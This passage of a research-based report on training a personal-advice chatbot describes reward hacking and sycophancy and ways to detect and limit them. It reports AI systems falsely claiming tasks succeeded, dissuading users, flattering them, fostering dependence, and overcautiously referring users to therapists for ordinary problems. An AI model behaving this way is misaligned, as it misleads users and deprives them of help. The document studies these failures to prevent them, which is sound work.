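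Filtering out harmful conversations before training worked better, but not reliably. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each conversation using several sets of instructions, none of which was clearly best. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder to detect.

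Williams and colleagues instructed their simulated users to reward bad advice, so one could object that the result was built in. They accept that parts of the setup are unrealistic and that they had no real users, but argue that it is enough if a small minority of people give such feedback. Their experiments show what training can do if these users exist, but don't measure how many there are. The share of ratings these users supply also matters. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible and rate replies ten times as often as everyone else, they provide 17 per cent of the ratings.

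The planned trial of the advice assistant could miss this kind of harm. If a new policy lowered the WHO-5 scores of 2 per cent of users by 10 points, the average would fall by only 0.2 points. Even if it pushed all of them over the PHQ-9 threshold, the share of users above it would rise by at most 2 percentage points, less than the 3-point rise that the trial can reliably rule out. About 32 of 1,600 users would be affected. The company should therefore recruit extra users who seem susceptible, such as people who already rely heavily on the assistant, and analyse their results separately.

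### What each safeguard needs someone to measure

| Safeguard | What the developer does | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Distance limit | Keeps the policy close to the starting model | The outcome at several distances |
| Correlation-based penalty | Makes the penalty for drifting depend on how well the proxy tracks the outcome | The correlation between proxy and outcome under the starting policy |
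| Reward targets | Stops raising each reward at a set level | The level at which raising it further stops helping |
| Ensemble | Gives less credit to replies on which several reward models disagree | Outcomes on replies that all the models like, in case they share an error |
| Fresh labels | Retrains the reward model on the policy's latest replies | Judgements of new replies after every round, and whether they still track the outcome |
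| Stopping rule | Stops training when expert scores fall, and updates the proxy | Expert scores at every checkpoint, and whether they still track the outcome |

Standard preference training already limits how far a model drifts from its starting point by penalising the drift. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. The penalty therefore doesn't show the company where to stop.

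The average distance can also be small even when the policy changes a lot for a few people. If a policy has a divergence of 5 with 2 per cent of users and behaves identically to the starting model with the rest, the average is 0.1, which is less than the 0.19 from picking the better of two replies for everyone. Companies should also measure distance separately for different groups of users.

### Setting the penalty by correlation

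Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a way to calculate how far a policy can safely move. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the behaviour of a starting policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when training on the proxy makes the true reward worse than the starting policy's. If r is the correlation, they prove that:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

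Both gains are in standard deviations under the starting policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², also measures distance between policies. It averages how many times as likely the new policy is to produce each reply as the starting policy, and subtracts 1. Unlike the KL divergence, it doesn't take a logarithm, so it grows much faster when a policy adopts rare replies. If the new policy always gives a reply that the starting policy gave one time in 1,000, the KL divergence is 6.9 and χ² is 999.

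Suppose training raises the proxy by one standard deviation and χ² is 1.2. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.58 standard deviations, and with 0.5, by at least 0.10. In the earlier example, one counsellor's ratings had a correlation of only 0.28 with the outcome. The formula then allows the true reward to fall by as much as 0.18 standard deviations, so users could end up worse off. Averaging several counsellors' ratings would strengthen the guarantee.

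The theorem's distance measure covers the situations a policy leads to as well as its actions. Laidlaw and colleagues show why this matters with a simulation of diabetes treatment in which the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. A policy could give only slightly less insulin at each step, yet over time leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

| Training in the diabetes simulation | True reward, in thousands |
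|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no limit | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a KL limit on each action | −73.4 |
| Proxy with a χ² limit on situations and actions | −47.6 |
| True reward itself | −43.4 |

Similarly, an advice assistant could make each reply only slightly more reassuring but, after 25 conversations, leave users far more dependent than the starting model would have. Limiting actions and limiting situations are equivalent when training treats each reply separately, but not when the company trains on whole trajectories.

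For ordinary single-reply training of a language model, the evidence for switching to χ² is weaker. The median true reward was 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty. That difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across five runs with the KL penalty. Both penalties did much better than training with no penalty, which gave 9.16. Laidlaw and colleagues also reported each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer could choose only by measuring the outcome.

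### Stopping each reward at its useful level

Companies often add several rewards together, for example for warmth, candour and safety, and each may stop being useful at a different level. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call the level past which a reward no longer helps its *proxy point*. One of their methods keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding each reward at its proxy point:

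training objective = closeness to the starting model + sum of weight × (reward − target)

The weights adjust during training. The weight on warmth rises when warmth is below its target and falls, possibly below zero, when warmth is above it. The assistant then gains no reward from becoming warmer than the target.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its reply matched the wording of a human-written one, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they trained it on either reward alone, a separate evaluation score rose and then fell. The best pair of target values for the two rewards also differed from the values at which the score peaked for each reward alone, so a company can't find the right levels of warmth and candour in separate experiments and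 then combine them.

Moskovitz and colleagues report that the constraints improved the evaluation score, but that score averaged automatic measures of text quality and included no human ratings. They found the targets either by comparing several complete training runs or by searching during a single run, and both methods required repeated checks against the evaluation score. Those checks took moments, whereas the advice assistant's outcome takes twelve weeks to measure.

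### Asking several reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained separately, for instance on different samples of the labels. The developer can use their lowest score as the reward. If four models give an odd reply a 4 and the fifth gives it a −1, the reward is −1, so training is unlikely to push the policy towards similar replies. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues showing that ensembles can reduce overoptimisation.

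Ensembles of reward models work best against errors that differ from one model to the next, such as scores that are too high by chance or erratic scores for unfamiliar replies. If all the models were trained on ratings from people who like reassurance, they will probably all score a reply like "they're probably just busy" highly.

### Fresh labels and when to stop

When a policy starts producing replies unlike those the reward model learned from, the developer can collect new labels on the latest replies and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with fresh labels each time, would raise the true reward by b·d·log k. With a = 1, b = 0.2 and d = 5, the true reward would be 3.4 with one round and 4.8 with four. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that each round works as well as the first. It also predicts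 that retraining won't reduce losses from lucky errors.

Ye and Benton did test repeated rounds in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. Stronger Claude models acted as the experts, giving written feedback and scores out of 100. Training directly on the experts' scores raised them by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans, but took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. The researchers wanted as much of this gain as possible from fewer judgements.

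In one procedure, a weaker model graded replies using a rubric based on an expert's feedback. After every 50 training steps, the expert scored 100 new replies. If the expert's scores had fallen by at least one standard deviation, the researchers stopped training and rewrote the rubric using fresh feedback. They stopped promptly because overoptimisation was hard to reverse. The procedure recovered about 35 per cent of the possible gain with 30 to 50 times fewer expert judgements. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and for the experiment plans, the rubrics did no better than the weaker model's original instructions.

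Training the grader on the expert's written feedback worked much better. It recovered all of the possible gain with a third as many judgements for the stories and a tenth as many for the plans. For the stories, it recovered about 80 per cent of the gain with as little as a twentieth of the judgements. Here the researchers updated the grader at fixed intervals rather than when the expert's scores fell. A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores began to fail within 200 steps in every round. Counsellors' written explanations may therefore be much more useful to the company than their scores alone.

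Ye and Benton also found that training on a grader could lower the expert's scores even when the grader agreed with the expert better than chance. That agreement usually fell during training, so a correlation measured beforehand can go out of date. They tested only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and their experts were language models that could answer immediately. Even the rubric method, which needed fewer expert judgements, used about 3,000 for the stories. At ten minutes each, those would take human counsellors 500 hours.

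Counsellors can score conversations within days, but users' outcomes take twelve weeks to measure, so the advice assistant needs a stopping rule for each. During training, counsellors could score 100 conversations at every checkpoint. If rubric scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the company would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of about 0.12 between two checkpoints. It should stop training when the scores fall, or when fewer users know, two days after a conversation, what they will do next.

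The company should also save versions of the policy at several distances from the starting model and test them on users at the same time. Testing four versions and the old policy would require 8,000 people to answer at twelve weeks. The company should start with versions close to the starting model and test more distant ones only if outcomes are still improving. If two versions do equally well, it should release the closer one. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, stopping at half the ideal distance keeps 75 per cent of the possible gain, while going to twice the ideal distance loses all of it.

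## Recognising behaviour that only looks supportive

Even if a company stops training at the right point, the counsellors who read its policy's highest-scoring conversations need to know what to look for, because a harmful reply can be kind, well written and popular with users. Most such replies involve *sycophancy*, which is agreement or endorsement that the evidence doesn't justify, given because it pleases the user. Overly cautious replies can also look responsible while leaving people without help.

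### Five patterns

Suppose a user writes that their sister forgot their birthday and that they cried all evening. The assistant replies, "That's so painful. She has clearly never valued you." The first sentence comforts the user, but the second judges someone the assistant knows only from two lines of text. This reply would score well on thumbs-up, hearts and a simulated user's mood, and the judgement probably raises all three.

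An assistant can also give a confident explanation before anyone has the facts. A user asks what it means that the man they are dating "needs space", and the assistant answers that he is overwhelmed at work and will be back when he is ready. The answer relieves the user's uncertainty, so they feel better and report in an end-of-session survey that the conversation helped. Answering "It's over, block him" would be the same mistake, but a rubric that gives points for candour might reward it because it sounds more candid.

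Another user writes, "OK, I'll call her tomorrow, thanks." The assistant congratulates them, then offers to work out what her silence last month meant, even though the user already has a plan. A reward based on conversation length or return visits favours this offer. Some follow-up questions are useful, so the inspector should ask whether any likely answer would change what the user does next.

Taking over decisions is harder to spot because users ask for it. A user wants help answering a text, and the assistant writes the message, tells them to wait three hours before sending it, and asks them to come back with the reply. Doing this once is ordinary help, but after fifty such messages the person receiving them is more or less corresponding with the assistant. Satisfaction ratings reward this pattern, and so would one measure in the company's own outcome statement, the share of users with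 a settled question. The statement's limit on users who feel unable to make everyday decisions alone is meant to catch this.

An overly cautious assistant may refer users to professionals by reflex. Suppose a user feels low because a friend hasn't replied for a week. The assistant says it is sorry, explains that it can't advise on personal relationships, and recommends a licensed therapist. A safety classifier would pass this reply, and so would a rubric that gave points for recommending professional help but deducted none for needless referrals. The referral protects the developer from blame for bad advice, but the user still doesn't know what to write to their friend.

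The same recommendation would be right for someone who had stopped eating or was thinking about suicide. To make a referral useful, the assistant explains what kind of help would suit the problem and how to get it, and keeps helping with whatever it safely can.

### Empathy without endorsement

Comfort and agreement, which are both distinct from tone, often come in the same sentence, so raters and reward models can easily confuse them. Suppose a user shouted at a friend who arrived forty minutes late because of a cancelled train. The reply "That must hurt" is about the user's feelings, which the user knows best, while "They treated you badly" is about the friend's conduct and needs evidence.

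| | Endorses the shouting | Doesn't endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "What a horrible evening. You had every right to shout at her." | "What a horrible evening. She couldn't help the train, though, so it might be good to apologise." |
| Neutral | "Shouting was a reasonable response to the delay." | "The delay wasn't her fault. An apology would be appropriate." |

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied tone and endorsement separately in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They asked 804 people to imagine themselves as the narrator in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum, where readers had voted that the narrator was in the wrong. The participants didn't know about the vote. Each read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done, in a style either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like.

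Approval made people feel much more in the right and less willing to make amends, whereas tone had no detectable effect on either. Making an assistant colder would therefore probably not reduce the harm from sycophancy.

### What approval does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 models approve of what a user has done or plans to do. They tested GPT-4o, other commercial models from Anthropic and Google, and seven open-weight models. Given 2,000 forum posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. They also approved of the action in 47 per cent of 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

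The third set contained 3,027 general requests for advice, where people approved of the user's action 39 per cent of the time. The paper gives the models' rate as 48 per cent higher. That would be 87 per cent if the figure means percentage points, as the labels on the paper's chart suggest, or about 58 per cent if it means a relative increase. Either rate leaves out replies that took no clear side, and the typical model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests.

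Two more experiments tested the effects of approval. In one, 801 people read replies that the researchers attributed to either a person or an AI. In the other, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with an approving or disapproving model. The table shows how much approval changed people's average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

| Effect of an approving assistant | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
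|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A company that had collected only the data in the bottom four rows would have concluded that the approving model was better. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them rate it lower and trust it less, but approval influenced them just as much. Participants often described the approving models as "objective" or "fair", so asking users whether advice was balanced is unlikely to reveal the problem.

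In an exploratory analysis, approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A grader can easily count how often replies do this, but a model trained on the count could learn to add a passing "I'm sure she has her reasons". When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approving ones.

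The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The effects are differences between approval and disapproval, so they may partly reflect the disapproving model making people more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody established who had been in the wrong, so some participants who felt they were in the right may have been correct. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone repaired a relationship. The smaller effects in the live chats are the best guide to real use, but each participant had only one conversation.

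### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a markedly more sycophantic version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. It explained what had gone wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

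OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Testing changes separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering reply and each of three changes adds 0.4. The reply's net score is −0.6 with any one change but +0.2 with all three, at which point training starts to favour flattery.

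OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like the model. These tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies and patterns of use, and flattery could improve all of these.

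Some expert testers worried about the change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the model because the users who had tried it responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

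By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Press reports give return visits a larger role than OpenAI's posts do. The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success. It adds that a candidate for the April update, known internally as "HH", won its A/B tests because users came back more often. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* says the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

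The accounts conflict on how explicit the warnings were before the release. According to The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, whereas OpenAI's post mentions only a vaguer unease. The press summaries all draw on one investigation, so they don't corroborate each other, and OpenAI had an interest in how its post portrayed it. But in both versions, favourable user data outweighed the testers' doubts.

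Restoring the old version can't have removed the whole problem. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the same investigation, dates one of the first signs to March, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders were already receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to let volunteers try a model first. In its earlier post, OpenAI said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback and that it would now weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up on one reply, although response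 shift can distort it.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related patterns in 1.5 million conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They consider an interaction disempowering if it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, or the user's value judgements or actions less true to the user's own values. A transcript rarely shows whether this happened, so the study measured *disempowerment potential*, or whether the conversation could plausibly have had such an effect. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations from "none" to "severe", and Anthropic published the severe rates in a summary.

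| Kind of potential | What the conversation shows | Most common form | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant may be giving the user false beliefs | Sycophantic validation of what the user already thinks | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the assistant | Verdicts on somebody's character, such as "toxic" | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over personal decisions or actions | Complete scripts for messages and conversations | 1 in 6,000 |

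These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent for software development. The beliefs at risk of distortion were most often about what another person was thinking (a mild example is "They're probably just busy").

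In a cluster of about 50 conversations, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, to partners, relatives or people they were interested in. Many regretted it immediately and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

The ratings depend heavily on the classifier. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

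The researchers also analysed about 564,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8 per cent of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential, across all three kinds, but the paper shows how much higher only on a chart.

Timing may explain part of the difference. Both thumbs-up ratings and flagged conversations became more common over the period, with thumbs-up reaching 83.7 per cent in the best months. Even if people had rated flagged conversations the same as others from that month, the flagged ones could have scored up to 3.9 points above the average. The comparison also can't show how the same users would have rated a less disempowering reply, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

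Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, and often regretted it. But ratings stayed above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Users who regret a message that went badly can give a low rating, but they can't easily do the same for a false belief they still hold.

### A preference model that does not care either way

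Sharma and colleagues then tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models (reward models trained on preferences) gives higher scores to disempowering replies. They wrote 360 conversations meant to invite such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used best-of-n sampling to pick the ones the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies did not change the share of disempowering picks much.

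This result is milder than the thumbs-up data would suggest. The preference model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, not raw user approval, and it didn't push the assistant towards or away from disempowerment. A developer who wants less of this behaviour therefore has to reward something else.

One pair of replies shows how hard it is to decide what counts as supportive. An overwhelmed user with a deadline hasn't eaten by early afternoon and tells the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives nearly the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation better, and ends by asking what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. The study's grader classed the first as disempowering, though many people would think it kinder to someone too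 overwhelmed to choose.

The grader also fails to catch excessive caution. Its instructions count refusing and recommending a professional as ways of resisting distortion, and they don't penalise needless referrals. Sharma and colleagues used it only for measurement, but if it were used as a reward, an assistant that sent everyone to a therapist would get full marks.

The researchers studied only conversations with Claude and assessed each one separately, so they couldn't see a pattern that builds up over many conversations. Each of the advice assistant's 25 conversations might be rated no higher than "mild". Anthropic makes the same point about its current safeguards, which operate mainly on individual exchanges.

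### The case for warmth

Removing sycophancy can also remove something people value. When OpenAI moved ChatGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, many users were upset, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes one who wrote that it "feels like someone died" and another who called GPT-4o "my partner, my safe place, my soul". The article concludes that these people need help that a chatbot can't give. The Star's *The day ChatGPT went cold* (2025) describes a composer in Paris who began by asking about flowers and within weeks was discussing traumas from his youth.

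OpenAI then set a final retirement date of 13 February 2026, and some users protested again. By then, only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimates at about 100,000 people. The protesters complained that GPT-5.2 was cold, partly because of guardrails OpenAI had added to detect possible health problems and discourage the relationships some users had formed with GPT-4o.

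These protests show how attached people were, but not whether the attachment was good for them. People object to losing a real source of comfort, but they also object to losing an assistant they had come to depend on and that was making their lives narrower. Treating the protests as proof of benefit repeats the mistake of treating retention as wellbeing, but a company that treats them as proof of dependence may take support away from people who were doing better with it.

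A psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study suggested that warmth may keep people in the chat long enough to hear advice they don't want. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, tone made no detectable difference to people's judgements, so the sensible default is to keep the warmth and remove the unjustified approval.

Newer models may do better than the ones Cheng and colleagues tested, which included the 2024 model GPT-4o. Anthropic reports that its models have become less sycophantic across generations. Independent evidence from 2026, such as Transluce's evaluation, is stronger for obvious emergencies than for everyday advice. For example, a user who wants to hear that somebody is "just busy" gives a model little sign that anything is wrong.

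### Four checks

Reading conversations at random would miss most of the serious cases. If severe reality distortion occurs in one conversation in 1,300, a random sample of 100 has about a 7 per cent chance of including one, and raising that chance to 95 per cent would require about 3,900 conversations. Inspectors should concentrate on conversations about relationships and health, and write test cases that make bad behaviour easy to see.

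To test whether an assistant favours whoever is telling the story, the inspector writes each conflict twice with identical facts, once from each person's side, and asks who was in the right. If the assistant sides with the first person in 70 of 100 conflicts when that person tells the story, and with the second person in 65 when the second person tells it, it must have agreed with both sides in at least 35 conflicts. An assistant that never takes sides would pass this check, so the set should include conflicts in which one person is plainly at fault.

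One test varies the evidence and holds the emotion fixed. In one version of the prompt, the user is miserable because someone who is travelling until Thursday hasn't written by Wednesday. In the other, the user describes the same misery in the same words, but the person hasn't written for three weeks and has been answering mutual friends. The assistant should be equally kind in both, but only in the first should it suggest that the person is busy. If it does so 80 per cent of the time in the first version and 75 per cent in the second, it is responding mostly to the misery.

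The same method exposes reflexive referral, which is recommending professional help whatever the problem. The inspector keeps the user's tone constant and changes the problem, from a week without a text to a month without proper sleep to a plan for suicide. The share of replies that recommend professional help should start low and approach 100 per cent as the problems become more serious. If it is already 90 per cent for the week without a text, the assistant isn't distinguishing between the problems.

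An inspector can test whether sycophancy grows with the length of a conversation by asking the same final question after one reply, after 20 and after 100. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most clusters of conversations with potential for reality distortion got worse as they went on, while those involving value judgements or actions more often stayed level. It helps to run two long versions, one in which the assistant has agreed with the user throughout and one filled with unrelated small talk. If only the first makes the final answer more sycophantic, the earlier agreement is the cause, not the length. The inspector should also run the test with memory of past conversations switched on and off, because OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

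The long versions can also show whether the assistant lets people leave. The inspector has the simulated user announce a plan and say goodbye, then counts how often the assistant opens a new topic.

The company can ask the same people to rate the same conversation when it ends and again two weeks later. In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, this separated two assistants that had looked almost identical at first. For personal advice, the company should compare types of conversation. If ratings fall sharply where the assistant wrote the user's messages but hold up where it helped them write their own, the messages it wrote are probably doing harm.

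A second rating won't reveal a false belief the user still holds, so the company should also ask about facts, such as whether the other person has written back.

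## Following up real users over weeks and months

Inspecting an assistant's answer to a user doesn't show whether that user is better off three months later. To find out, the company has to randomly assign users to different versions of the assistant and ask them months later how they are doing. Several research teams have run trials like this with chatbots. Participants often liked the chatbots, but few of the trials found that participants' lives improved.

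### How many people to follow

The number of people a trial needs depends mostly on how small a difference it has to detect. If d is the difference between two groups' averages, in standard deviations, the usual formula for the size of each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size d. The advice assistant's 2-point target on the WHO-5 corresponds to a d of 0.1, so the trial needs about 1,570 people per group to answer at twelve weeks. If 30 per cent drop out, the company has to recruit 1,570/0.7, or about 2,240, in each group.

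| Difference to detect (d) | People who must answer, per group | People to recruit if 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 560 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,240 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 8,970 |

The company can reduce these numbers by also surveying people at the start, because much of the variation in final scores comes from differences that already existed. If WHO-5 scores at the start and at twelve weeks correlate at 0.66, as life satisfaction scores did in the Leipzig study, adjusting for the starting score removes 44 per cent of the variation, so about 890 answers per group are enough.

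Small trials can easily miss effects that would matter across millions of users. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. But a trial with about 92 people per group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.41 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so Replika could have helped or harmed people moderately without the trial showing it.

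### What the control group does

A trial shows only whether an assistant is better or worse than what the control group got. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave some students a wellbeing app called Flourish and put others on a waiting list. If the app group does better, the reason may be the app's content, the attention, or the expectation of feeling better. Guingrich and Graziano had their control group play word games, so both groups at least had a daily task.

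In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had everyone talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. One group discussed a problem with health, work or relationships, and the control group discussed hobbies and interests. Because both groups talked to an AI, the comparison isolates the effect of discussing a personal problem but can't show whether talking to an AI did people any good.

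*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned people to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without AI, and the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

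When a company is deciding whether to release a new version, the natural control is the version people already use. That comparison can't show that either version is better than no assistant, so the company could add a group of volunteers who agree to go without one for twelve weeks. Some of them will probably use a competitor's product anyway, so the company should ask them whether they did.

### Assigned use and free use

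People who spent more time with ChatGPT in Fang and colleagues' trial ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to continue beyond five minutes, and someone whose relationship ends in the second week may both talk to ChatGPT more and end the month lonelier. Surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression have the same problem. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) note in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that it is unclear which causes which.

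Adjusting for time spent can also undo the benefit of randomisation. In the ChatGPT trial, people assigned to voice talked for an average of 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day, depending on the style, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Some comparisons between voice and text hold this time constant, so they compare someone who typed for six minutes because they had a lot on their mind with someone who talked for six minutes because the voice was engaging.

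The company could instead let people use the assistant as they like and compare everyone assigned to each version, including those who hardly open it. This keeps the comparison fair but makes the measured effect smaller. If a version improves wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations among people who use it, and only half of those assigned to it do, the average gain is 0.1, and the trial needs four times as many people as it would if everyone used it. In the Flourish trial, 43 per cent of students met the recommended minimum of two days a week throughout.

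### Time, dropout and subgroups

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed its participants for five days, and Cachia and colleagues followed theirs for six weeks. Both periods are much shorter than the advice assistant's twelve weeks. A shorter trial is better than none, but researchers may mistake the effect of novelty for a benefit, or the trial may end before a harm has built up.

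More people drop out of longer trials, and those who leave may be the ones the assistant failed. Suppose 30 per cent of each group don't answer the final survey, and the rest show a gain of 2 points with the new version. The average gain across everyone disappears if the people who didn't answer are 4.7 points worse off on the new version than on the old one. Equal dropout in both groups doesn't rule this out, because bored users may leave one version while distressed users leave the other.

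Akbulut and colleagues analysed only the people who completed all five sessions, 992 of the 1,107 who started. Cachia and colleagues analysed everyone they assigned, though only 66 per cent completed all four surveys. The second approach is safer, but it still requires an assumption about the missing answers. The company should therefore pay some of the people who dropped out to complete a short final survey, and check whether they differ from the rest.

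People's reports can also differ from what they do. Akbulut and colleagues found that people didn't report sharing more about themselves with an assistant that remembered previous sessions, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster than with an assistant that had no memory. The company should therefore ask users of the advice assistant both whether they feel closer to their friends and whether they saw a friend that week.

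Comparing subgroups requires a much larger trial. If heavy and light users each make up half of a trial, detecting a difference of 0.1 between the effects on the two halves takes about 6,280 people per version, four times as many as detecting an overall effect of 0.1. Counting individuals who get much worse is an easier safeguard. Luettgau and colleagues counted people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety worsened reliably or crossed a clinical threshold, and found similar rates in every group, about 6 to 8 per cent.

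### What happened after people took the advice

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. About 95 per cent answered the follow-up survey two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who had discussed hobbies. Among people with the most severe problems, 62 per cent said they followed it.

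People who had discussed a problem had no better wellbeing than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, they scored 0.09 lower than the control group on a combined measure of wellbeing. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so the trial makes even a modest advantage from discussing a problem unlikely.

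People who followed the advice reported larger gains than people who didn't, but people who followed suggestions about hobbies reported equally large gains. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better, so the difference isn't proof that the advice worked, though a company could easily present it that way. The trial also covered only one conversation, with a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies, so it is weak evidence about the effects of 25 conversations without a filter.

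### When the appeal fades and the wish to continue grows

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of repeated use. A *steering vector* is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The team used one to make five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and inclined to form a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a survey a month later.

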